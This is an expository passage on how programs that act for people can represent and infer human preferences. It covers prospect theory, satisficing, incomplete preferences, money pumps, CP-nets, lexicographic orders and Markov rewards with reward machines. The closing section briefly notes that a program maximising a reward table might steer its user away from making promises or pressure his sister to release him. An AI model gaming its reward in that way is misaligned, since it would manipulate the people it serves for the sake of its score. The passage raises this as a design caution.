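The best-known descriptive alternative to expected utility is prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) assigned values to gains and losses instead of to final wealth, with losses counting more than gains of the same size. They also replaced probabilities with decision weights, which are higher than the probabilities when these are small and lower in most other cases.

The weights account for Allais's pattern. In the later version of the theory, a weight applies to the chance of winning at least a given amount. One curve that researchers often use for gains gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.19, an 11% chance 0.20, a 99% chance 0.91 and certainty 1. Going from 10% to 11% adds 0.01, while going from 99% to certainty adds 0.09. Let $0 have value 0, $1 million value 1, and $5 million value v. Then A is worth 1. B is worth 0.91 + 0.19 × (v − 1), since it offers a 99%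 chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $4 million more. A is worth more than B if v is below about 1.47, and D is worth more than C if v is above about 1.05. Anyone with these weights and a v between those figures will show the pattern. Expected utility can't produce it, because v would have to be both below and above 1.1.

A program that ignores the weights will misinterpret the answers to lottery questions. The traveller was indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a 75% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. A program that assumes maximisation gives Bangkok a utility of 0.75. But if she weights chances by the curve above, a 75% chance of Cardiff has a weight of only 0.57, and that is Bangkok's utility to her. If the program then chooses between a 20% chance of Bangkok and a 14% chance of Cardiff, again with Amsterdam otherwise, it calculates 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 for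 Bangkok and 0.14 for Cardiff, and picks Bangkok. She would much prefer the chance of Cardiff, which by her own weights is worth 0.22, compared with 0.15 for the chance of Bangkok.

### How large are the departures?

Economists disagree about how much of this behaviour is just noise. The dispute concerns a second problem from Allais's paper, the common ratio effect. People who prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000 often prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, although the second pair is the first with every chance divided by four. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so random slips have more influence on the second choice. A utility maximiser who sometimes slips might choose the certain $3,000 in 80% of trials but the 25% chance of $3,000 in only 60%. An experimenter who compared the two percentages would wrongly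 report a violation of expected utility theory.

McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) therefore asked people to value the lotteries instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that valuations are also unreliable when people make random errors. They recommend a stricter test on choices, which counts someone as preferring an option only if she chooses it more than half the time. The imaginary maximiser above passes this test, because she takes the $3,000 option most of the time in both pairs. By this test, 41% of 143 published experiments show the common ratio effect and 7% show its reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, both figures are 10%. The effect therefore seems to be real for the sums and probabilities that experimenters have traditionally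 used, but a designer shouldn't count on it elsewhere.

Independence may not be the main problem. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested all the conditions of expected utility together. Each subject made 50 decisions, dividing a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in one of three equally likely states. Prices varied between decisions, so the researchers could measure inconsistent choices as wasted money. They calculated how much of each subject's budget they had to write off as waste before her choices would fit a given theory.

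Only 16.1% of the subjects made choices that fitted some utility function perfectly, and nobody's fitted expected utility. With an allowance of 5% for waste, the results were:

| Standard that the choices meet | Share of subjects |
|---|---|
| Some utility function | 63.1% |
| Some utility function that respects dominance | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 16.1% |

Respecting dominance means preferring a lottery that offers a better chance of reaching some sums and at least as good a chance of reaching all the others. People sometimes violate dominance, though it's hard to see why they would. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) cites an experiment by Birnbaum and Navarrete in which most subjects chose the dominated lottery. For 85.1% of Dembo and colleagues' subjects, departures from consistent ordering and dominance were larger than the additional departure from expected utility.

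This supports expected utility in one way, since its leading rivals also assume ordering and dominance, so switching to one of them would correct only the smaller part of the error. But it also counts against the idea that everyone's choices fit some utility function.

Rival theories improve more on expected utility when people don't know the odds. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg suggested that people avoid bets with unknown probabilities in ways that no single set of beliefs can explain. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) compares the experiment above with one in which 154 subjects knew the probability of only one state. Overall, these subjects were about as close to expected utility as those who knew all the odds. But with a 10% allowance for waste, expected utility fitted only 28.6% of them, while using the better of two more flexible models for each subject raised the figure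 to 50.0%. One model gives extra weight to the worst case, and the other treats the three states as equally likely without requiring independence. The worst-case model did better for 42.9% of subjects and the other for 44.8%, so a designer who picks either one for all users will fit a large minority of them badly.

### Stopping at a good enough option

A person may fail to maximise because the problem is too big. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people usually can't find the best option, so they satisfice, meaning they set a standard and take the first option that meets it. Thomason's diner, for example, has more than 400,000 combinations of food and wine to choose from. She quickly finds a reasonably good meal, thinks of a few alternatives, weighs the trade-offs and orders, often completely confident that the meal will be satisfactory.

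Satisficing makes choices depend on the order in which the options appear. Suppose a tenant would score four flats at 62, 71, 84 and 93 out of 100, and takes the first one that scores at least 80. If she views them in that order, she takes the 84 and never sees the 93. If she views them in reverse, she takes the 93. A program that has the full list of flats and assumes maximisation will infer from the first search that she prefers the 84 to the 93. Given both searches, it will infer that her preferences are inconsistent, even though her tastes haven't changed.

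The best reply is that stopping early can itself be a form of maximising, once the cost of searching is included. Psychologists call this approach resource rationality: people make good use of limited time and thought. For the tenant, we can work out the standard. Suppose that the next flat is equally likely to have any score from 0 to 100, and that each viewing costs her the equivalent of 2 points. If the best flat so far scores 80, the next one has a 20% chance of being better, by an average of 10 points. The expected gain is 2 points, exactly the cost of looking. She should therefore keep searching if her best flat scores less than 80 and stop if it scores more. In general, if a viewing costs c points, the best standard is

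100 − √(200·c).

The standard falls to 60 if each viewing subtracts 8 points, and rises to 90 if each subtracts half a point. Simon's rule of thumb is the optimal policy, and the theory also predicts that the tenant will become less choosy when viewings subtract more points.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend resource rationality as a way to interpret behaviour. They cite work that explains habits as a way to avoid the effort of planning, and point out that a program using this approach can allow for mistakes and give more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer. But the approach is easy to abuse. If the tenant takes a flat that scores 60, a theorist can always say that the burden of a viewing must have been equal to 8 points for her. That explains her choice only if there is separate evidence of the burden, such as the hours she spent travelling. The calculation also assumes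 that she knows how good flats tend to be and can work out her standard without effort.

A designer can use the idea without believing that people optimise their searches. The program should record which options the person considered and treat her choice as evidence about those options only. She stops at 80 because viewings take her time and effort, but a program that can check a thousand listings in a second should keep looking for the 93 rather than copy her standard.

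### When a small bonus doesn't help

The objections so far are compatible with people having a complete ranking that they apply badly. A more radical objection is that they sometimes have no complete ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. After long thought, this person prefers neither option.

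Perhaps she is indifferent. To find out, we can offer her a small bonus, say an extra $50 a month if she moves. Moving with the bonus is clearly better than moving without it. If she were indifferent between staying and moving, she would now have to prefer moving with the bonus to staying:

if Move⁺ ≻ Move and Move ~ Stay, then Move⁺ ≻ Stay.

But the $50 doesn't settle her choice. So she wasn't indifferent, and since she didn't prefer either option, her preferences are incomplete.

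This is the small-improvement argument. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz treated such cases as the mark of incommensurability, and held that neither option is better and they aren't equally good. Ruth Chang agrees, but argues that the options are still comparable because they can be "on a par". A utility function can't represent incommensurability or parity, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

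One reply is that indifference isn't always transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups is indifferent between them, but not between the first cup and the last. Perhaps $50 a month is like a grain of sugar. This reply works for tiny improvements but is weak here, because Ines notices the $50 and definitely wants it.

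A better reply is that Ines has a ranking but hasn't discovered it yet. The encyclopedia distinguishes gaps in a ranking that reflection would fill in exactly one way, gaps that it could fill in several ways, and gaps that nothing can fill, perhaps like the choice between losing the pyramids of Giza and losing the giant panda. The small-improvement argument can't show which kind of gap Ines has. More questions will help her if she has a ranking to discover, but otherwise they will only produce an arbitrary answer.

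Gaps like this are hard to detect in experiments because most experiments require people to choose. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) first found that about half their participants behaved in a way that conflicted with assuming both completeness and certainty independence. Certainty independence means that mixing the same sure payment into two options leaves their order unchanged. They then ran a second experiment to find out why people behaved this way. About half of those who did acted as if their preferences were incomplete. About a third seemed instead to like leaving the choice between a risky bet and one with unknown odds to chance, and the behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations. By these figures, roughly a quarter of all participants showed incompleteness that a taste for randomising couldn't explain. Further experiments ruled out mistakes,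 regret and distorted probabilities as the cause.

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 people online to compare pairs of gambles. One gamble, for example, paid $14 if a dictionary's word of the day three days later was not a verb, and $2 otherwise. For each pair, a subject could rank either gamble higher, rank them the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. To encourage honest answers, the researchers used each subject's rankings to estimate her preferences, then paid her whatever the estimate implied she would choose in a question she never saw. They left "don't know" answers out of the estimate, so a subject had a reason to give a ranking only when she had one.

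In this setting, 39% of subjects said at least once that they didn't know, but subjects gave that answer in only about 3% of comparisons. Uncertainty about the odds doesn't seem to be the main cause. Among subjects who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% gave that answer at least once, and the share was about the same in another version where the researchers stated the odds. The share rose to 76% when the researchers made the gambles more complicated.

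Nielsen and Rigotti also had their subjects compare the same gambles without the "same" and "don't know" options. Subjects then violated transitivity far more often, and indifference and incomplete preferences explained about a third of these violations. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports a similar pattern for people who may put off choosing. Most of those who did so departed from maximisation mainly by hesitating, rather than by making inconsistent choices.

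Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices still approximate people's tastes fairly well in simple experiments. This is the best defence of assuming completeness, and it works well for small sums of money. It doesn't extend to Ines, whose options differ in kind. If a form makes her choose, and she ticks "stay" to get to the next page, a program that assumes completeness will record that she ranks freedom above security. It may then turn down a well-paid job abroad on her behalf because of a nearly arbitrary choice.

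### The last apple

Social rules cause a different problem. In a 1993 example from Sen, a dinner guest can take an apple from the fruit basket or go without. If the basket holds two apples, she takes one. If it holds only one, she leaves it, because taking the last apple would be rude. Her first choice suggests that u(apple) > u(nothing), and her second suggests the reverse. A utility maximiser who chooses an option should still choose it when other options are removed, but the guest leaves the apple once the other one is gone.

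The guest seems sensible, so her choices don't show that people are irrational. We can still model her as a utility maximiser by describing the outcomes in more detail. "Taking an apple and leaving one for someone else" and "taking the last apple" are different outcomes, so they can have different utilities. If taking one of two apples has a utility of 2, having nothing has a utility of 1, and taking the last apple has a utility of 0, she maximises utility both times.

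The reply is right about the apple but dangerous as a general strategy. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome pointed out that if theorists may redescribe outcomes without restriction, the conditions on preference rule out nothing. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, which violates transitivity. A theorist can say that "A when B was the alternative" is a different outcome from "A when C was the alternative", and do the same for B and C. There are now six outcomes instead of three, and each appears in only one choice. Transitivity does not constrain three comparisons that have no outcome in common, so the violation disappears. The same method can make any other pattern of choices satisfy the conditions.

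Broome's solution is to distinguish two outcomes only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple deprives somebody else, so the guest may count it as a different outcome from taking an apple when there are more left. Somebody who prefers the first of three identical tins of soup to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first has no such difference to point to. The drawback is that the theory is no longer purely formal, because somebody has to decide which differences it is reasonable to care about.

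Allais's lotteries are a harder case. Someone who picks B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million, and might regret it bitterly, whereas someone who picks D and draws ticket 1 has given up only an 11% chance of a million. It seems reasonable to treat "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as a separate, worse outcome. If nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 1.3, then without regret B has an expected utility of 0.13 + 0.89 = 1.02, which beats A's 1. Regret comes with only one ticket in 100, so A wins only if regret lowers utility by more than 2, making it more than twice as bad as winning a million is good. Some people may feel that strongly. But anyone who defends this redescription is committed to regret of that size, and we can ask the person choosing whether it sounds right.

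A program describes an outcome using only the features it stores. If those features don't include how many apples are left, the program will learn from the full basket that the guest likes apples, and will hand her the last one in front of everybody. But if it has a feature for every circumstance, it could fit all her past choices and still predict none of her future ones. A new feature should therefore be tested on new cases. If "last one" is a real feature of the guest's preferences, it ought to predict whether she takes the last slice of cake.

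### The stamp dealer

The guest's manners are no reason to think that she ought to choose differently. To show that people should satisfy the conditions, defenders of the normative claim need an argument that violating them is bad for the person who does it. The most famous such argument is the money pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to exchange a stamp for one she prefers. She walks into a shop with A. The dealer sells her C for A and 10 cents, then B for C and 10 cents, then A for B and 10 cents. She now has A again and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

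The argument assumes that she can trade stamps for money and will always pay something for the next exchange, however much she has already paid. It also assumes that she doesn't look ahead. Suppose she knows that the dealer plans to offer these three exchanges and will close the shop if she refuses one. She can then see that if she swaps C for B, she will go on to swap B for A. She prefers C to A, so she will keep C. She will have paid 10 cents for it and be no worse off by her own standards. Wlodek Rabinowicz has described a more persistent dealer who can exploit even a customer with foresight.

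Cyclic preferences can harm people even without a dealer to exploit them. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one, which makes a negligible difference to his pain and earns him $10,000, but he can never turn it down. Every step looks worth taking, but in the end he would gladly give up his whole fortune to be back at 0. An app that asks its user only about the next small step could lead her to a similarly bad outcome.

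Other arguments for transitivity don't depend on losing money. Donald Davidson compared preference to length, and argued that we wouldn't understand "prefers" if it could go round in a circle, just as we wouldn't understand "longer than" if it could. Others observe that someone whose preferences among three options form a cycle gets no guidance from them about which to choose when all three are available.

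None of this shows that preferences should be complete. Ines could swap moving with the bonus for staying, since she doesn't prefer either, and then swap staying for moving without the bonus, losing $50 a month for nothing. But she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up, which doesn't require her to rank freedom against security. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that rational agents need not comply with expected utility theory. The stamp dealer's trades needn't work on someone with Allais's preferences either, because her preferences needn't contain a cycle. There are money pumps against people who violate independence, but they assume that partway through a lottery she will ignore the prizes she could have won earlier, which is close to what she rejects.

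The money pump is therefore a good argument against cycles, but a poor one for the whole theory. It applies most strongly to the program itself. A human collector would probably get suspicious after the second round, but a trading program could repeat the cycle thousands of times before anybody noticed. The designer should ensure that the program's own decisions never form a cycle, even if the record of its user's preferences has gaps.

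### Prediction and motive

Large datasets have made the as-if claim easier to test. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson and colleagues collected people's choices on around 10,000 pairs of gambles, in the largest experiment on risky choice up to then. They trained neural networks to predict the choices, restricting some to the form of expected utility theory and others to that of prospect theory. The restricted networks could learn any utility or weighting curve, so each theory was tested in the form that best fit the data.

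Prospect theory predicted people's choices between gambles better than expected utility theory did. With enough data, a neural network did even better if the value it gave to one gamble could depend on the other gamble in the pair. The researchers then built a simpler model that was nearly as accurate. It has two utility curves and two weighting curves, and switches between them depending on the pair. This is a problem for any program that stores a single number per outcome, since the best number seems to change with the alternatives. However, the networks predicted the proportion of people who would choose each gamble, so the results describe a population and may not hold for a particular user.

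Four years later, Binz and colleagues (2025) went beyond gambles in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in Nature. They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of participants excluded from its training data better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment. Its predictions also generalised to tasks with a new cover story or a changed structure.

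Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but doubt that it works the way people do. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues report that it can recall far longer strings of digits than any human. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Liu and Ding removed the instructions from several tasks or replaced them with misleading ones. In some tasks Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the psychological models did, although a person following the new instructions would have behaved differently. It had apparently learned patterns in the answers that don't depend on understanding the task. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Namazova and colleagues had Centaur generate whole sequences of choices by itself and found that these differed systematically from human ones.

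These criticisms matter little for a program that only needs forecasts, such as one that decides how many umbrellas a shop should order, as long as conditions stay the same. But a program that acts for someone needs more than a forecast. If it had relied on a model that predicted Allais's pattern perfectly, it would have chosen lottery D for Savage, who regarded that choice as a mistake once he had seen the table.

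Predicting a person's choices correctly doesn't identify her motive, because different utility functions can fit the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more. But her purchases also perfectly fit a utility function that gives a value of 1 to buying exactly ten apples followed by two oranges, and presumably 0 to everything else. That function doesn't help predict what she will buy on her next visit to the shop. The paper also cites Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who showed that the same behaviour can fit a person who is trying to satisfy her preferences and one who is trying to frustrate them. If her choices maximise u, they also minimise −u, and a preference for simpler explanations doesn't settle which explanation is right.

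Researchers often infer people's values from their choices without comment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Suppose two clients have the same age, salary and savings, but Ruth wants to retire because she is ill and Colin because he is bored. A model given only those three facts will make the same forecast for both, and may correctly predict that they will retire at 60. Data on thousands more clients like them would make the forecast more reliable without revealing why either wants to stop. Offering them an interesting new job could reveal the difference, because it might persuade Colin to keep working but wouldn't address Ruth's illness.

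## Choosing a form in which to store preferences

Most options a program compares are combinations of features, like the meals on Thomason's menu, and there are too many to rank one at a time. Each compact way of storing preferences assumes some structure in the person's tastes. The designer needs to know which preferences a given form can express, which questions to ask the person, and how a program computes with the stored answers.

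### Adding up scores

The most common form is additive utility. It scores each feature separately, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds:

U(x) = w₁·u₁(x₁) + w₂·u₂(x₂) + … + wₙ·uₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the option's features. Each u runs from 0 for the worst value of its feature to 1 for the best, and the weights sum to 1.

Suppose a tenant is choosing a flat and gives rent a weight of 0.5, the commute 0.3 and light 0.2. Rents in the town run from £900 to £1,500 a month, and commutes from 10 to 60 minutes. She scores light by eye.

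| Flat | Rent | Commute | Light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal Street | £1,020: 0.8 | 50 min: 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.40 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.52 |
| Mill Lane | £1,200: 0.5 | 25 min: 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.12 = 0.58 |
| Park Road | £1,380: 0.2 | 15 min: 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.10 + 0.27 + 0.20 = 0.57 |

Mill Lane wins narrowly. If she moved a tenth of the weight from rent to light, Park Road would win by 0.65 to 0.59.

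To fill in the model, the designer asks for the best and worst value of each feature, uses lottery questions to score the values in between, and then asks about trade-offs to set the weights. Ten features with five values each need only 50 scores and ten weights, enough to rank almost ten million options.

The weight of 0.5 on rent is the value of going from the highest rent on the scale to the lowest, a difference of £600 a month. It is easy to misread as meaning that rent is half of what matters in life. Taking ten minutes off the commute is worth 0.06, or £72 a month, and the tenant can say whether that sounds right. If a programmer later narrows the rent scale to £1,000–£1,400 without changing the weights, the implied value of ten minutes falls to £48 a month, although the tenant's preferences haven't changed.

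Adding scores for separate features is valid only if the features don't interact. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) defines the basic condition, preferential independence. A set of features is preferentially independent of the others if the person ranks its values the same way whatever values the others take. An additive model needs this to hold for every set of features. If at least three features matter and some technical conditions are met, this is also enough for an additive model to rank outcomes that are certain.

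Furniture can break it. On a six-month lease the tenant wants a furnished flat, but on a five-year lease she would rather bring her own things. Everything else being equal, the short lease requires

u(short) + u(furnished) > u(short) + u(unfurnished),

so furnished must score higher. The long lease requires the reverse, and no choice of weights will help.

Preferences over lotteries are harder to represent with an additive function, because features can interact without reversing anyone's ranking. Suppose the tenant always prefers a bright flat to a dim one and a short commute to a long one, and can choose between two coin flips. The first gives her either a bright flat with a short commute or a dim flat with a long one. The second gives her either a bright flat with a long commute or a dim flat with a short one. Both offer an even chance of a bright flat and an even chance of a short commute,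 so every additive function assigns them the same value. She may still much prefer the second, because it rules out a dim flat with a long commute, which would leave her with hardly any daylight all winter.

The usual repair is to score the interacting features together:

U = u(rent) + u(lease, furniture) + u(commute, light)

Pigozzi and colleagues use the term generalised additive independence for scoring features in groups and adding up the group scores. A group needs a bigger table than its features would need separately. With ten features of five values each, joining three features raises the number of scores from 50 to 160. Joining all ten requires the full table of almost ten million entries that the designer was trying to avoid.

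### Changing one feature at a time

Many people who would struggle to give weights can easily say that they like white wine with fish. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, stores statements like this. For each feature, the designer asks which other features affect the person's preference about it. These are its parents. The person then ranks the feature's values for each combination of the parents' values. A small dinner network has an arrow from the main course to the wine, and three entries:

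- Main course: fish over meat.
- Wine with fish: white over red.
- Wine with meat: red over white.

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives the same wine rule as a common example and adds the essential qualification, "all the rest being equal". Each entry compares only dinners that differ in one feature. To rank the dinners, start with meat and white wine and improve one feature at a time:

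1. Change the white wine to red. The diner prefers red with meat.
2. Change the meat to fish and keep the red wine. She prefers fish.
3. Change the red wine to white. She prefers white with fish.

The full ranking is therefore

fish with white ≻ fish with red ≻ meat with red ≻ meat with white.

The main course takes priority over the wine, so fish with the wrong wine ranks above meat with the right one. Boutilier and colleagues find this priority somewhat surprising, since nobody asked the diner which mattered more. A diner who can't stand red wine with fish will object to step 2, and her objection reveals a mistake in the first entry, because she prefers fish only when it comes with white wine. Reading a few derived comparisons back to the person is a useful check before relying on the network.

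A CP-net stays small if few features have many parents. Twenty yes-or-no features with at most two parents each need at most 80 entries. Finding the best option is also fast. The program starts with the features that have no parents, sets each to its preferred value, then works down the arrows. If the kitchen has run out of fish, it fixes the main course as meat and then picks red wine. Boutilier and colleagues describe a medical record that works this way. The doctor who writes it prefers to hide the CT scan and show the X-ray with its regions marked. When a reader zooms in on part of the scan, the program keeps that choice fixed and recalculates the rest, so the X-ray appears plain with a summary of the notes beside it.

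Comparing two given options can be much harder. To prove that the diner prefers one dinner to another, the program has to find a chain of single improvements between them. For yes-or-no features, this takes at most quadratic time if the network is a tree, but it is NP-complete for some networks without cycles, so no known method is always fast. A shop that only wants to list its products in a sensible order can do an easier check: whether putting one product above another would contradict anything the customer has said. For networks without cycles, a program can sort a whole list this way quickly.

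Some pairs stay unranked however long the program searches. Suppose the diner prefers fish to meat and a window table to one by the door, and neither preference affects the other. Fish at the window is best and meat by the door is worst, but if the fish restaurant has only a table by the door and the steakhouse has one at the window, the CP-net doesn't rank the two. An additive model would use its weights to rank them. The diner may know which she would prefer, since a ranking is often missing from a CP-net only because nobody asked the person to compare the options.

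Longer chains of features leave similar gaps. In another of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, the main course affects the choice of soup, and the soup affects the choice of wine. The network doesn't determine whether a dinner with only the main course wrong is better or worse than one with the right main course but the wrong soup and wine.

Indifference causes a stranger problem. Suppose the diner likes fish and meat equally but keeps her rules about wine. If "equally" means with the same wine, then

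fish with white ≻ fish with red ~ meat with red ≻ meat with white ~ fish with white,

and she prefers a dinner to itself. What she presumably means is that fish with white is as good as meat with red. The designer can record that by treating the course and its wine as a single feature with four values.

### Rules of thumb and goals

Everyday preferences are often generic, meaning they compare kinds of things. Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one. He was comparing tables of similar height, wood, finish and price, not claiming that every round table was better than every square one.

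In the late 1990s, researchers in qualitative decision theory argued that automated systems need generic statements of preference as well as numerical utilities, partly because situations arise that nobody foresaw. A woman who moves to a new town can't use the scores she gave her old shops, but "I'd rather have a short drive than low prices" still helps her choose where to buy food. People also usually give instructions in generic statements. "Italian rather than Chinese tonight" covers hundreds of restaurants in five words. And a table of utilities is little help when a preference changes or somebody wants to know the reason for a decision.

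These researchers also treated goals as generic preferences. On this reading, when Aethelred says he wants to retire at 60, he prefers outcomes in which he does so to otherwise similar outcomes in which he doesn't. Unlike a fixed requirement, this preference doesn't commit him to retiring at 60 no matter what he would have to give up.

The same researchers acknowledged that generic statements rarely settle trade-offs. They suggested a hybrid in which the program keeps the statements, finds a utility function that fits them, and uses that function to calculate. If a recommendation looks wrong, the designer changes a statement and derives a new function, so the calculations still reflect the stated reasons.

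Sometimes one statement is enough. Suppose the tenant gives no weights and says only that rent matters no more than the commute and light together. Mill Lane's lead over Canal Street is

−0.3·w(rent) + 0.5·w(commute) + 0.3·w(light).

Since w(rent) is at most w(commute) + w(light), this is at least 0.2·w(commute). Mill Lane therefore scores higher than Canal Street under every set of weights that fits her statement and gives the commute a positive weight. Pigozzi and colleagues describe methods that classify such an option as necessarily preferred. The program can drop Canal Street and ask next about the other two flats, whose order still depends on the weights.

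### Priorities and partial orders

A client who says "safety first" may be asking for a lexicographic ordering, which ranks options by their most important feature and uses the next one only to break ties. Dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. The program stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each option instead of a single utility.

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that vectors of expected utilities, compared lexicographically, can represent preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except perhaps continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) adds an axiom called Safety First, under which any lottery with a chance of disaster, however small, is worse than every lottery without one. This violates continuity, because no mixture of disaster and a good outcome is exactly as good as a mediocre but safe outcome.

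If an ordering over lotteries ranks options by safety first and uses comfort only to break ties, no utility function can represent it with a single number for each option. Suppose that for every probability of staying safe there are two options, one comfortable and one not. A utility function would have to leave a gap between their two numbers, and gaps for different probabilities couldn't overlap. Each gap would contain a different fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as probabilities between 0 and 1, but there are fewer. In practice, adding the two scores with a large weight on safety often gives the same order. If unequal risks always differ by at least one in a million and comfort scores run from 0 to 10, any weight above ten million is enough.

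The harder question is whether the client means it. Someone who literally put safety first would never cross a street to pick up ten dollars, or ten million. Nearly every real option carries a slightly different risk, so ties would be rare and comfort would almost never count. The obvious fix is to ignore small differences in risk, but this can create a cycle. Suppose a program treats risks within one in a million of each other as equal:

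| Route | Risk per million trips | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 |
| C | 1.6 | 3 |

The program picks route B over A and C over B for comfort, but A over C for safety, so its choices form a cycle. A fixed cap on risk avoids this. If every route with a risk below two in a million counts as safe enough, the program picks C, the most comfortable.

Preferences that cap an average can violate independence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows this for constraints on expected rewards. For example, a taxi service might want the most comfortable ride with at most a 10% chance of being late. It picks a ride with a 10% chance of being late and a comfort of 5 over one with a 12% chance and a comfort of 9. Then each option is changed to a 50% chance of the original ride and a 50% chance of a plain ride that is never late and has a comfort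 of 0. The chances of lateness fall to 5% and 6%, both within the limit, so the service now picks the option that includes the more comfortable ride. This violates independence because mixing both options with the same plain ride has reversed the service's preference.

Vectors can also represent someone who doesn't rank her values at all. Ines is choosing between staying in a democracy and moving to a richer country without political freedom. Score each option on freedom and on security, and call one better only if it is at least as good on both and better on one:

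| Option | Freedom | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 9 | 2 |
| Move | 2 | 9 |
| Move with $50 a month more | 2 | 9.1 |

A partial order fits what Ines says because it can rank moving with the $50 bonus above moving without it, while leaving both unranked against staying. Giving each option a range of utilities, and ranking one option above another only when their ranges don't overlap, wouldn't work as well. Ranges wide enough to leave staying and moving unranked would probably also overlap for the two versions of moving, so the model wouldn't show that she definitely wants the $50.

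A program that stores preferences as a partial order returns every option that no other option beats, which may be too many. Suppose one option beats another only if it scores higher on every feature. If scores are random and independent, the probability that a given option beats another is 1/4 with two features but 1/1,024 with ten, so with a long list of features the program eliminates almost no options.

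### Rewards and promises

Programs that plan a sequence of actions usually store preferences as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step based on the current state and the action taken. The program then tries to maximise the expected total. Computer scientists call these rewards Markovian because they don't depend on how the current state came about. The reward hypothesis in reinforcement learning, the field that trains programs by reward, is the claim that maximising such totals can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes.

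Promises are a problem for it. Suppose an assistant plans Martin's week. On Monday his sister asks whether he will sit with their father on Friday evening. If he promises, it is better to go on Friday. If he doesn't, it is better to work late. Suppose also that by Friday the program's state contains only the day, the time and where everybody is. Then the rewards must satisfy

R(promise) + R(visit) > R(promise) + R(work late)

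R(no promise) + R(work late) > R(no promise) + R(visit),

which is impossible. This is the contradiction from the furnished flat again, with days in place of features. A total of rewards is an additive utility over time, so it can't represent a case in which an earlier step reverses the value of a later one.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markovian reward function. In one example, the right action in one state depends on what the agent does in another. They also give efficient algorithms that find a reward function for a task or report that none exists, so a designer can check before training.

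Bowling and colleagues found the exact conditions. The person's preferences over histories must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and one more, which makes the utility of a step t followed by a future h equal to

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. Adding a step at the beginning can shrink the difference between two futures or wipe it out, but it can't reverse it. Martin's promise does reverse it.

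Attitudes to risk can cause the same trouble. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. Suppose the person values the average total minus three times its variance. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, worth 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the random number always gives a total of 1, which is worth 1. The best choice depends on the random number, so the agent has to remember it.

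The remedy in both cases is to put the relevant history into the state. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this takes careful work by the designer. Storing everything isn't practical, since ten possible events a day produce 10³⁰ different histories in a month. A reward machine stores only what matters. It is a small set of memory states with rules for moving between them, and it gives a reward for each move. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes its role as keeping just enough memory to turn history-dependent rewards back into ordinary ones. Martin's machine needs two memory states:

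| Memory | Event | Reward | New memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | He makes the promise | 0 | Promised |
| No promise | He visits on Friday | 1 | No promise |
| No promise | He works late on Friday | 2 | No promise |
| Promised | He visits on Friday | 1 | No promise |
| Promised | He works late on Friday | −3 | No promise |
| Promised | His sister releases him | 0 | No promise |

The program now plans with the ordinary state and the memory together, and standard learning methods work again. But a program that maximises the rewards in the table would have Martin avoid making promises, or pester his sister on Thursday to release him. The designer has to penalise these behaviours too, or let Martin decide when to make and cancel promises.

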